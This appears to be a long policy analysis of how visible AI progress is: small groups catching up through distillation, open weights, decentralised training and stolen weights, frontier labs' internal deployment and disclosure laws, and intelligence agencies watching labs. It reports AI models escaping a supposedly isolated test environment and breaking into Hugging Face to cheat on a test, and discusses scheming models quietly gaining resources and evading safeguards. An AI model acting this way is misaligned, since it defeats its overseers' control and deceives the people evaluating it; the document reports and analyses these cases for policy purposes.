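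The MIRI figure describes how fast followers catch up, and followers, unlike leaders, can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of its training compute. A small group would benefit from that saving, but only because somebody else had already paid to train the larger model. Distillation may not fully explain the speed of progress, since some studies that try to exclude it still find very fast progress. The article's own guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

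#### From 100,000 chips to 1,000

Suppose that a capability takes 100,000 chips today and that a small group has 1,000. The requirement has to fall by a factor of 100. If it falls *r*-fold each year, the wait is:

years = log(100) / log(*r*)

The leaders also use the better algorithms, and they start with 100 times as much computing power as the small group. If their computing power keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, their advantage after *t* years is 100 × 5ᵗ.

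| Annual fall in compute needed | Wait until 1,000 chips are enough | Leaders' advantage in compute by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | about 85,000-fold |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | about 6,300-fold |
| 30-fold | 1.4 years | about 900-fold |

Even at the fastest rate, the small group would reach today's frontier only after the leaders had moved far past it. Better chips would shorten the wait, but they would also help the leaders.

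Some capabilities are dangerous even in the hands of a group that acquires them late. Epoch AI points out that if a frontier model can help a novice make a biological weapon, small groups will be able to train a model that does the same a few years later. Governments would have those years to prepare. A group that far behind the frontier would not gain a decisive strategic advantage, because that depends on being ahead of everyone else.

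### Improvements that need large computers

The table may also overstate what a small group could do, because it assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier estimate was that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When the team removed improvements from a small model, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another tenfold, so the total gain for small developers was less than 100-fold.

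Most of the rest came from two changes that help more as training runs grow. The larger was the transformer. In small experiments, it was about 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI. So although its inventors could test it on eight chips, companies with thousands of chips got most of the benefit.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. Gundlach and colleagues trained only tiny models and extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude. The 2024 study behind the threefold estimate found a similar effect negligible in published results. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test it.

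*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until its owner has enough compute to exploit it. In that case, a basement team could make a brilliant discovery and see no benefit. However, according to the same paper, developers with limited compute might find algorithms suited to small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past research may have favoured large scale partly because of who was doing it.

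### Ways around the cost of training

#### Open-weight models

Some companies publish their models' weights (the adjustable numbers, or parameters, that make up a model), so anyone can download a finished model and change it. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. A small group can therefore have a nearly current model without training one. For example, it could run DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on two servers of eight H100s each.

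Downloading a model's weights is the easiest of the shortcuts and the hardest to notice. Once someone has the weights, the developer can't take them back or see how they are used. A cloud provider might notice if the group rented many chips, but thousands of ordinary customers run the same models.

An open-weight model doesn't give the group a lead, because everyone else can download it too. The group would still need chips to train a successor, and often the training data as well. The four-month lag behind released models also understates how far behind the group would be, because companies use internal models that they have not released. The lag could matter much more in a takeoff, when AI would improve much further in four months. Companies might also stop publishing weights at that point, leaving the group with whatever it had already downloaded.

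#### Training across many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link several data centres from communities that train a model over the internet. Only rich organisations can afford to link data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, for example, describes a single training run that draws 10 GW across a dozen sites. Training over the internet could in principle let a small group use strangers' computers.

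The main technical obstacle is slow connections. Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging their changes to it. Epoch AI calculates that a simple version of this would take 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over ordinary home connections. Newer methods let each site work alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary of its changes.

These methods work. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters trained over the internet by volunteers who each supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. It scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each fragment of training text), the run took about 5 × 10²³ operations. Even this large volunteer effort therefore delivered only about a tenth of the computation that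 a $50 million cluster of 1,000 H100s could do in 100 days.

Epoch AI found that training over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training had grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch thinks this is unlikely to happen by 2030, mainly because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, a protein-simulation project and the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have trained a model of GPT-4's generation in 100 days.

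In *Import AI 398*, Jack Clark nevertheless imagines many models growing across scattered computers, "below the waterline of the monitoring systems" that AI policy relies on. His concern is well founded for rules that apply only to large data centres, but a project that recruits hundreds of strangers is hard to keep secret. In the Covenant run, every participant held a copy of the model, so any of them could have published it. *Agora* (2026) reports a run by Pluralis Research in which 330 machines, most with consumer chips, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days. Each participant held only part of the model's weights. That protects the model from theft, but it also means that no single group could have the complete model for itself.

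A group could avoid involving strangers by owning all the chips, but it would have to buy them, and the seller would have a record of the sale. Spreading the chips over many sites would not make them cheaper.

#### Stolen weights

A thief could obtain a frontier model, perhaps an unreleased one, without paying to train it. If laboratory security is as lax as Hendrycks and Khoja think, a disloyal employee or a skilled criminal group might manage this, though states have far more experience with such espionage.

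A small group that stole a model would get only that version. Without the developer's staff, data and chips, the group would struggle to train the next one, and the stolen model would fall behind quickly during a takeoff. The stolen model would be most dangerous if it could already do AI research by itself, because the group could then use it to develop a successor.

The owner of a stolen model has the best chance of noticing the theft, since it can watch for large data transfers and investigate employees. But it may have reasons to keep the theft quiet, so a government might not hear of it. A cloud provider could recognise a stolen model only if it inspected what its customers ran, which most customers would resist.

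### Checks by cloud providers

A cloud provider knows who pays it, how many chips they use and for how long. Governments could require providers to verify their customers and report unusual ones. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers. It would also have required American providers to report some large training runs.

Identity checks would make it harder for an anonymous buyer or a sanctioned organisation to rent chips. They would do much less to hinder a registered company with a plausible business plan. A provider has no obvious reason to single out one start-up that rents 1,000 chips, and it can't see what the same customer rents from competitors. Lower reporting thresholds would catch more small projects, but officials would have to sort through reports on many universities and ordinary businesses.

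### Who might try

Hobbyists are the least likely to succeed alone. Eight H100s running for 100 days would perform slightly less computation than it took to train INTELLECT-1, a volunteer-trained model that Epoch AI rates about level with a small coding model of the same period. A hobbyist might have an important idea, but could hardly test it at full scale without showing it to someone with more chips.

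The most plausible candidate is a start-up in stealth, meaning one that hasn't yet announced what it is doing. It has money, trained staff and a commercial reason to stay quiet, and nobody would think it odd if it rented chips. But its investors would know roughly what it was trying to do. They would also want to sell the results, which would end the secrecy, unless they expected to gain much more by waiting.

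A wealthy individual could pay for a project without outside investors. Many people could spend $50 million, and a few could spend the $5 billion that 100,000 H100s would cost. But a project that large would be about as easy to find as a state's, because people could notice its cooling plant and the departure of the researchers it hired away.

Criminal groups mostly want income, and open-weight models already give them useful tools for free, so they have little reason to spend years training their own. Stealing a model to use or sell suits them better, and a sale could put frontier weights in the hands of a state or a better-funded private group.

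### An idea or a matter of scale?

If one of these groups obtained a model that was good at AI research, it might be able to keep improving the model on the chips it already had. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) works out when AI progress could keep accelerating without any new chips or human researchers. The share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research that each unit of compute yields must both increase fast enough.

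Tadepalli estimates the returns on research effort for capability and efficiency. A return above 1 means that each doubling of cumulative effort more than doubles the benefit. Both returns must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with ranges that extend well below 1. In simulations that account for this uncertainty, progress keeps accelerating 49% of the time.

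The size of the group doesn't appear in these conditions, so a basement project could in principle have a small intelligence explosion of its own. But size does affect the speed. In Tadepalli's equations, 100 times the staff and chips produce 100 times the research, and progress rises with research to the power λ, which is 1 or less because researchers duplicate one another's work. From the same starting point, the larger laboratory would therefore progress 100^λ times as fast:

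- 100 times as fast if λ = 1
- 10 times as fast if λ = 0.5

This quantifies Christiano's objection that a small group will do research more slowly than everyone else. The group would need a head start large enough to make up for its slower pace, or rivals that had chosen or been forced to stop.

The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which a small group would run short of first. It also assumes that more researchers can't make up for lower ability. Tadepalli thinks it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Running many copies of an old open-weight AI model may fail for the same reason.

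A small group is most dangerous if the next advance is an idea that needs little compute and that large laboratories have missed. Monitoring data centres would not reveal such an advance. If progress depends mainly on scale, small groups will keep reaching capabilities only after large laboratories do, and governments can focus their monitoring on the few organisations with the most chips.

Researchers could help to show which is true by testing new methods at several model sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues did, but with much larger models. Small groups are at a lasting disadvantage if the benefits of new methods keep growing with scale, but they become a greater concern if those benefits stay the same or shrink.

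Recent progress does not seem to have come mainly from raw scale. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up at Anthropic, and Epoch AI notes that models generally improved over a year in which training compute grew little. But Epoch's author suspects that the improvement came from better data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. Large laboratories can also test their ideas at full scale. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

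A small group's best chance probably comes when the field changes direction. Clark noticed that after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, several Chinese companies soon built competitive ones. But those companies had far more money than a basement project, and they were following a method already shown to work. There would be stronger evidence of danger if a small team reached an important capability before any large laboratory, without distilling it from a larger model. The volunteer projects have not come close. Covenant-72B, trained in the open by people with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips each, roughly matched a model that Meta had released in 2023.

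## What AI companies can keep from the public and from governments

A frontier laboratory has the chips, data and staff that a basement project lacks, and it does not need to hide them. It can still keep quiet about what its newest model can do, because it decides when to release the model, who may use it and how much to publish about it.

### Hiding a model inside a known company

Companies usually keep a new model from the public through internal deployment, in which staff use the new model while customers use an older one. The company may release the new model months later or not at all.

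Outsiders normally learn about a model from its users, researchers who test it and competitors who study it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only by its developer produces no such evidence. Engineers can also retrain an internal model on company data every day, connect it to new tools and split it into variants, so it may become more capable without there being a distinct new version to announce.

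A company can also release a model only to chosen customers. The public then knows the model exists but can't test it. Even a model on general sale may differ from the one staff use. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which companies keep for their own research and which carry out any request, including those the public version would refuse.

Companies can withhold their methods even more easily. In 2020 OpenAI published a detailed description of GPT-3's architecture, training method and data. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes public disclosure of these details today as minimal.

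### Why a company might stop releasing its best models

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote the first long treatment of the problem, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. They expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them, and doubt that those systems will always be released. A model that can do AI research may be worth more to its developer for that research than as a product. Selling access would also give competitors a tool to speed up their own research. If the first company to reach human-level AI stands to take most of the profit, each company has a reason to cut back its releases until it gets there.

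Stix and colleagues think the danger comes from what a company may allow an internal model to do. Safeguards often make a model less useful, so a company may relax them for its own employees. It may also let the model read confidential code, use large amounts of compute and change the software that trains its successor. A scheming model, one that secretly pursues aims its developers don't share, could use that access to gain resources unnoticed. Or the model might work as intended and give the company so much economic and political power that democratic institutions could no longer restrain the company. Stix and colleagues want companies to test models before internal use and before release, limit which staff can use them, and tell government agencies what the models can do.

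Their evidence for a retreat from public releases is thin, as they acknowledge. The clearest example is Safe Superintelligence, which says its only product will be a safe superintelligence. The larger companies need customers' money to pay for chips, and they have continued to release models after using them internally. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) lists Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as examples. Long delays before release are therefore much better documented than a permanent end to public releases.

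### Whether secret training is wrong

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks companies should promise not to train artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best people at every intellectual task. He predicts that the first company to build it will hide it for some months while using it to create more powerful AI, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, tougher competition and an order to stop.

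Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would make AI development less safe because few people would be checking the AI. A few dozen staff would have to work out whether it was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Some faults in an AI's goals do little harm because people notice and correct them, but others would lead the AI to prevent people from noticing. Once the AI is more capable than its developers, one fault of that second kind could be catastrophic, and Kokotajlo expects at least a few in hurried, largely automated development. He estimates that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem.

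Kokotajlo's ethical argument applies even if the AI is safe. The people controlling it would hold unprecedented power over everyone else, and could use that power to take over the government. He thinks even well-meaning leaders would be tempted to abuse it, for instance to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they had made while developing the AI.

He proposes that a company whose models reach agreed test scores should publish the results of its best internal models, along with a "safety case" explaining why it thinks they endanger nobody. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without permission. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company still used internally. He doesn't ask companies to publish their models' weights.

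#### Security, misuse and rivals

The main objection to openness is that it also helps people who would do harm. If a company gives 10,000 outside users access to a model, a spy has 10,000 accounts to try to steal, and a rival could train its own model on the answers. Competitors who hear of a breakthrough learn which line of research works and can more easily raise money to follow it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, add that rivals who saw a company move its compute to internal research might speed up their own. Details of the safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, get around them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that China could use stolen internal models to strengthen its military and train cheaper models of its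 own.

Kokotajlo accepts that his proposals have drawbacks. He once opposed openness because he thought announcements would make rivals race harder. He now believes rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out through spying. His argument is more persuasive about China than about American competitors, which probably spy on one another less and so would learn more from an announcement.

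Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public summaries and showing the sensitive details in confidence to regulators and trusted outsiders. This deals with most of the security objection, but a handful of trusted reviewers can't replace the thousands of critics Kokotajlo wants. The security objection is strong against giving many outsiders access to the models and much weaker against publishing test scores. Fist and colleagues think leading companies in both countries already understand most industry-wide technical measures, so publishing these would hardly change the balance between them. They make an exception for specific breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

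### How far internal models run ahead

Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first appears. The few documented delays are about that long or longer. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, in late 2022 and kept it internal until early 2024. Companies later disclosed these cases or journalists discovered them, so the sample may leave out the longest delays.

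If AI is now improving twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a delay of three to nine months hides progress that would previously have taken six to eighteen months.

The cases of 2026 are more mixed, because companies described some models without letting the public use them. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview but, according to Charnock and colleagues, released detailed test scores and disclosed a significant leap in hacking ability while the model was still unreleased. It also said that staff had used the model widely late in development, and reported an average fourfold gain in their productivity.

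That last figure could lead outsiders to overestimate how fast research is moving, whereas secrecy could lead them to underestimate it. Staff can finish individual tasks four times as fast without the whole research programme speeding up as much, and Anthropic's public risk report that August put the overall speedup at less than twofold.

OpenAI has published 722 papers by a mathematics model it has not released. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) that the same model was behind the company's claim the previous month about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians can check the proofs, many of them by computer, but they can't tell from the papers what else the model can do.

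On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Two months later the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic cited their companies' voluntary pauses when they called for tighter rules (Grande, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, 2026). Cancelling a release does not in itself stop a company from using a model internally, so the public may know about a danger without knowing whether the model is running.

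### Who learned of the 2026 incidents, and when

A company may also be slow to disclose an accident because it doesn't know one has happened. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* describes how the models exploited an unknown flaw in a server to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information that would let them cheat on the test. One of the models was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

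OpenAI's own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage of it give the sequence:

| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The models attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own models were probably responsible | 9 |
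| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly | 10 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish detailed reports | 46 |

OpenAI told the public within about a day of identifying its models as the likely source of the attack. However, the victim had noticed the attack first, and for about a week OpenAI did not know what its models had done. The accident also revealed an unreleased prototype. A hidden model's actions in the outside world can reveal it, provided that somebody outside is watching and can trace them.

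The delay was much longer in a case involving an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June 2026, but OpenAI learned of it only in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Depending on the day in August, OpenAI was unaware for 44 to 74 days and then took 10 to 40 days to report. More than half of the delay therefore came before the company knew, and a stricter reporting deadline would not have shortened that part, though better monitoring of its own models might have.

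### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model when they offer it to others. They don't have to publish one for a model they use only internally, but large developers must send the state a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. Large developers must also publish a general framework for assessing those risks, and review their assessments before using a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper note that the law does not define "extensively", so a company might treat months of heavy use as part of development.

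The summaries contain conclusions but not the underlying test data, and the law gives California no independent way to check them. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that passes an assessment in January and then changes daily throughout February. By March it could be far more capable, even though the company judged each change too small to report.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical rules on internal use. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and by then developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register with the state, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Officials will learn from registration which companies to watch, but not what models those companies have. Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, resembles California's law but adds independent audits of compliance. An auditor might catch a misleading account that California officials would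 have to take on trust.

The states also set different deadlines for reporting a critical safety incident. California allows developers 15 days from discovery, and New York allows 72 hours. Both states require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's report on the Medicare portal would have met California's 15-day deadline only if the company had learned of the access on or after 26 August. It would have missed a 72-hour deadline if the company had learned of the access at any time in August. These comparisons are only illustrative, since the portal access may not count as a "critical" incident and California's law requires reports to a state office, not to a foreign government.

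Lawyers disagree about whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment, which Pistillo calls an open question. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, including for its "own use". It exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that a model used to develop commercial products shouldn't qualify. A company could respond that it is still doing pre-market research and testing, which the Act also exempts. Even if the Act applies, Kwon and Casper think European officials would mostly see a general description of how the company manages risk. The company must submit detailed reports on a model's capabilities when it places that model on the market.

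| Law | In force | Internal models | Outside check | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Confidential risk summary every three months | None required | Protection for some risk staff |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same, and the developer must register | None required | No protection in the Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to California | Independent audits | Similar to California |
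| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Disputed | Officials can request documents | EU whistleblower directive |

#### Whistleblowers

When officials can't check a company's account, they depend on employees to tell them if it is wrong. California protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, with monthly updates on the company's response. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer who trains a dangerous model but has no formal responsibility for risk could be left unprotected.

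In Europe, the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. If the Act turns out not to cover internal deployment, though, secretly using a powerful model would not breach it. A US federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees who report dangers to public safety or national security as well as violations of the law. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and it was still pending when Fist and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

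#### Promises and proposals

Companies can choose whether to disclose much of what a government would want to know about a takeoff. Fist and colleagues find that no disclosure requirement covers the vast majority of information about how far companies have automated their research. No American law requires a company to announce that an internal model exists or to publish the model's test scores.

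The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, comes closest to filling that gap. It would require companies to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would create a federal version of the confidential reports on internal use. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as still in committee.

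Pressure for disclosure has grown since October, but most of the new material consists of promises and drafts. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the federal government more information about how AI is used to build new models. In November Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill that would protect whistleblowers and bring in outside evaluators, who would have to report imminent danger within 72 hours. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reports, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Later that month California published recommendations for further legislation, including continuing oversight of developers, as Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As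 AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

On 3 December officials met the six technology companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord in September. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These details come from a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The auditors are to verify the safety of the models, but the public may not learn what they find.

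### How long a company could keep quiet

A company can probably hide a model's abilities from the public for three to nine months without doing anything unusual. The delay could be a year or more if the company was cautious about releasing the model, as OpenAI was with Voice Engine. A very useful model is harder to hide for longer, because people would ask questions if the company's products or research suddenly became far better. The company could avoid those questions by using the model only to build its successor, which is also the use that matters most in a takeoff.

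A company's own government is in a better position, but disclosure law helps it less than one might expect. If a dangerous capability is equally likely to appear at any point in a quarter, the average wait until the quarter ends is six and a half weeks, and the company must then write its summary. If research is moving at ten times its ordinary pace, six and a half weeks brings more than a year of progress at the ordinary pace. A dishonest or careless company could conceal the capability for longer, until an employee, an auditor or an accident revealed it. Government testers and evaluators embedded in the company may learn of it sooner, where the company lets them in.

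Kokotajlo doubts that a company would want to hide its project from the White House. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, whereas one whom the company had told in advance, and asked for help in keeping the technology from China, would be more likely to regard the whistleblower as a traitor. On this account, the project would be kept secret from Congress, state regulators and most of the civil service, but a few people around the president would know about it. This political prediction has no direct evidence behind it, though the Manhattan Project's leaders also worked hard to hide their project from Congress.

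Rivals can often guess which problems a company is working on, since everyone in the industry knows roughly which ones come next, but they find it harder to learn which solution worked. A foreign intelligence service can find out both by breaking into the company's network. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about America's most advanced models than American national security officials do.

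## How intelligence agencies watch AI laboratories

American officials are at a disadvantage to foreign spies, partly because the spies ignore the US laws that restrict what American agencies may collect on an American company. An agency watching a laboratory may want to know whether a project exists, what its models can do or what its leaders plan to do with them. Most methods are much better at revealing some of these things than others.

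| Method | Existence | Capability | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sources | Good for large commercial projects | Only for models the developer publishes or sells | Weak, since public statements may mislead |
| Recruited insiders | Good | Good if the source does technical work | Good if the source is senior |
| Intercepted communications | Good once the agency has a target | Patchy | Often the best method |
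| Cyber intrusion | Good once the agency has a target | The best method | Depends on whose files the intruder reads |
| Official access | Little to add, as the company is already known | Good for the models the company shows | Fair, through regular conversation |

### Spying on foreign laboratories

Much of what analysts need is public. In June 2025 the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, published the addresses, computing capacity and main backers of 207 AI data centres in China, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. One of the sites lies about 30 yards underwater off Hainan, and Strider traced its backers' links to the Chinese military. Such records show where a site is and who owns it, but not how good its models are.

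An insider can report on all three subjects if an agency recognises the right person and asks the right questions. Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former case officer, doubts that American case officers, who recruit and run foreign agents, are ready to do this. His article, *Espionage in Our AI Future*, appeared in the CIA's journal. Headquarters can ask officers for particular facts, but they may fail to report other useful information because they don't see its value. Mulligan wants every officer to have basic training in AI and an up-to-date list of what to look for, including the performance and security of frontier models and incidents in which developers lost control of one.

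Mulligan also thinks AI researchers may have unusual reasons to become sources. Many have mixed feelings about their work, and a researcher who fears that AI could destroy humanity may not care which country wins the race. He would tell such a person that only the United States can ensure that AI is developed carefully, though a Chinese recruiter could say the same about China.

AI also makes it easier to fabricate secrets. Mulligan warns that someone with a plausible job title could use a language model to produce a steady supply of false reports, with forged documents to support them. Suppose, for illustration, 100 people offer an agency news of a secret AI project, and five are genuine. If vetting passes 90% of the genuine sources and 10% of the fakes, about 32% of the accepted sources are genuine. If AI doubles the number of fakes and raises their pass rate to 20%, that share drops to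 about 11%.

Meeting a genuine source is also becoming harder. Cameras already record where suspected intelligence officers go, and AI can search months of footage for signs of a meeting. Mulligan still expects human sources to become more valuable, because technical spying will be cheap enough for everyone and false information will be more common.

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden provide the clearest public example of an American intrusion into a Chinese technology company. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into Huawei's servers, read executives' emails and copied the source code of the company's products. The agency wanted to learn about Huawei's ties to the Chinese army and to use Huawei's equipment to spy on other countries. According to one internal document, the agency had collected more data than it could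 use.

An intruder in an AI laboratory could also read test scores and training logs, or copy the model and test it directly. Intercepted calls and messages are more useful for learning what the laboratory's leaders have promised to ministers or generals. Encryption makes interception harder, and people can avoid it by talking in person. Whether American agencies have sources or intruders inside DeepSeek or any other Chinese laboratory is classified.

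### Watching laboratories at home

American surveillance law treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "US person", like a citizen. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, an agency that wants to wiretap a US person for intelligence purposes must normally persuade a special court that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Since 2008, Section 702 of the Act has let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each, but it forbids them to target US persons. The CIA has no police powers or internal security role. The FBI can seek an ordinary criminal warrant, but building a very capable AI isn't a crime, so the project alone would give a judge no grounds to approve the warrant.

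Agencies can still secretly collect some information about American laboratories. If an engineer in San Francisco writes to a foreigner whom the NSA is targeting, the agency may collect the message. The FBI can investigate a suspected foreign spy on a laboratory's staff and learn about the laboratory's work in the process. Agencies also buy data from commercial brokers, and this data can include phone locations. No public record shows how far agencies have used these methods to follow AI progress in the United States.

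#### Testing agreements and compulsory reports

Asking a company about its models is usually simpler than spying on it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute, a government testing body, has since been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a framework for assessing frontier models and called for closer work with their developers, according to *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean for GovCons* (DeCesare, 2026).

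Government testers can learn a lot about a model that a company submits, but much less about models it hasn't submitted or about how a submitted model changes after the tests.

The government can also compel companies to report. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers tell the Commerce Department about their largest training runs, their security and their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. State laws now require some reports on internal models, but these go to state offices, not intelligence agencies.

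#### Clearances and embedded evaluators

Officials can share classified information with company staff who hold security clearances, for example about how foreign hackers are trying to get in. In return, officials regularly hear what the company has achieved and what it plans to do next. But cleared employees must keep secret whatever the government classifies, so a laboratory with many of them could end up telling the public less about its work even as it tells the government more.

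Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company for weeks or longer, with access to its data and staff. METR's work at Anthropic from August to October 2026 is the best-documented example. An embedded evaluator can see how staff use an unreleased model and how fast their research is moving, which a test of a single model can't show. But Anthropic consented to METR's work. METR is also a nonprofit, so what it learns reaches an agency only if its agreement with the company allows that or a law requires it. The GovAI proposals for embedded auditors and compulsory reporting would make governments less dependent on a company's goodwill.

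Officials already know of some results that the public doesn't. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, the NSA warned in late 2026 that unpublished discoveries by AI companies seriously threatened the security of encryption. The authorities added that the danger was neither immediate nor general. How the NSA learned of the discoveries isn't public, but the companies are the most likely source.

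### Chinese laboratories and the Chinese state

Chinese laboratories have much less legal protection from their own government. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. An unnamed senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services and would probably go on doing so.

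Information that a company is required to provide may still be inaccurate. The company can exaggerate its progress to win support, or play it down to avoid attention.

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The following month The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports and couldn't travel abroad freely. These limits make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to meet potential sources and for researchers to defect, as Vladimir Pasechnik did during a trip to France. The motive may be to prevent such contact or simply to keep valuable staff from taking jobs abroad, and neither report establishes which matters more.

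### The agencies' record so far

American agencies were interested in foreign AI long before it was powerful. Mulligan notes that in 1964 the CIA was already worried about Soviet advances in "artificial-intelligence". The agency had observed Soviet researchers using machine learning to quickly judge how serious a patient's burns were.

Recent presidents have told agencies to look harder at foreign AI than they seemed to when Bostrom wrote. In October 2024 Biden ordered a review of intelligence priorities to better detect foreign threats to American AI. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed agencies to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. In June 2026 he signed a memorandum calling for closer partnerships with AI companies and directing agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national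 security agencies to move faster on AI*). These documents show what the presidents wanted, but the number of analysts or spies now working on the subject and their findings are classified.

#### The DeepSeek surprise

Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, its staff told senior American officials that the company believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up five months later. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI, quoted by The Washington Times, called this a "jarring moment" for her company, its competitors and the US government.

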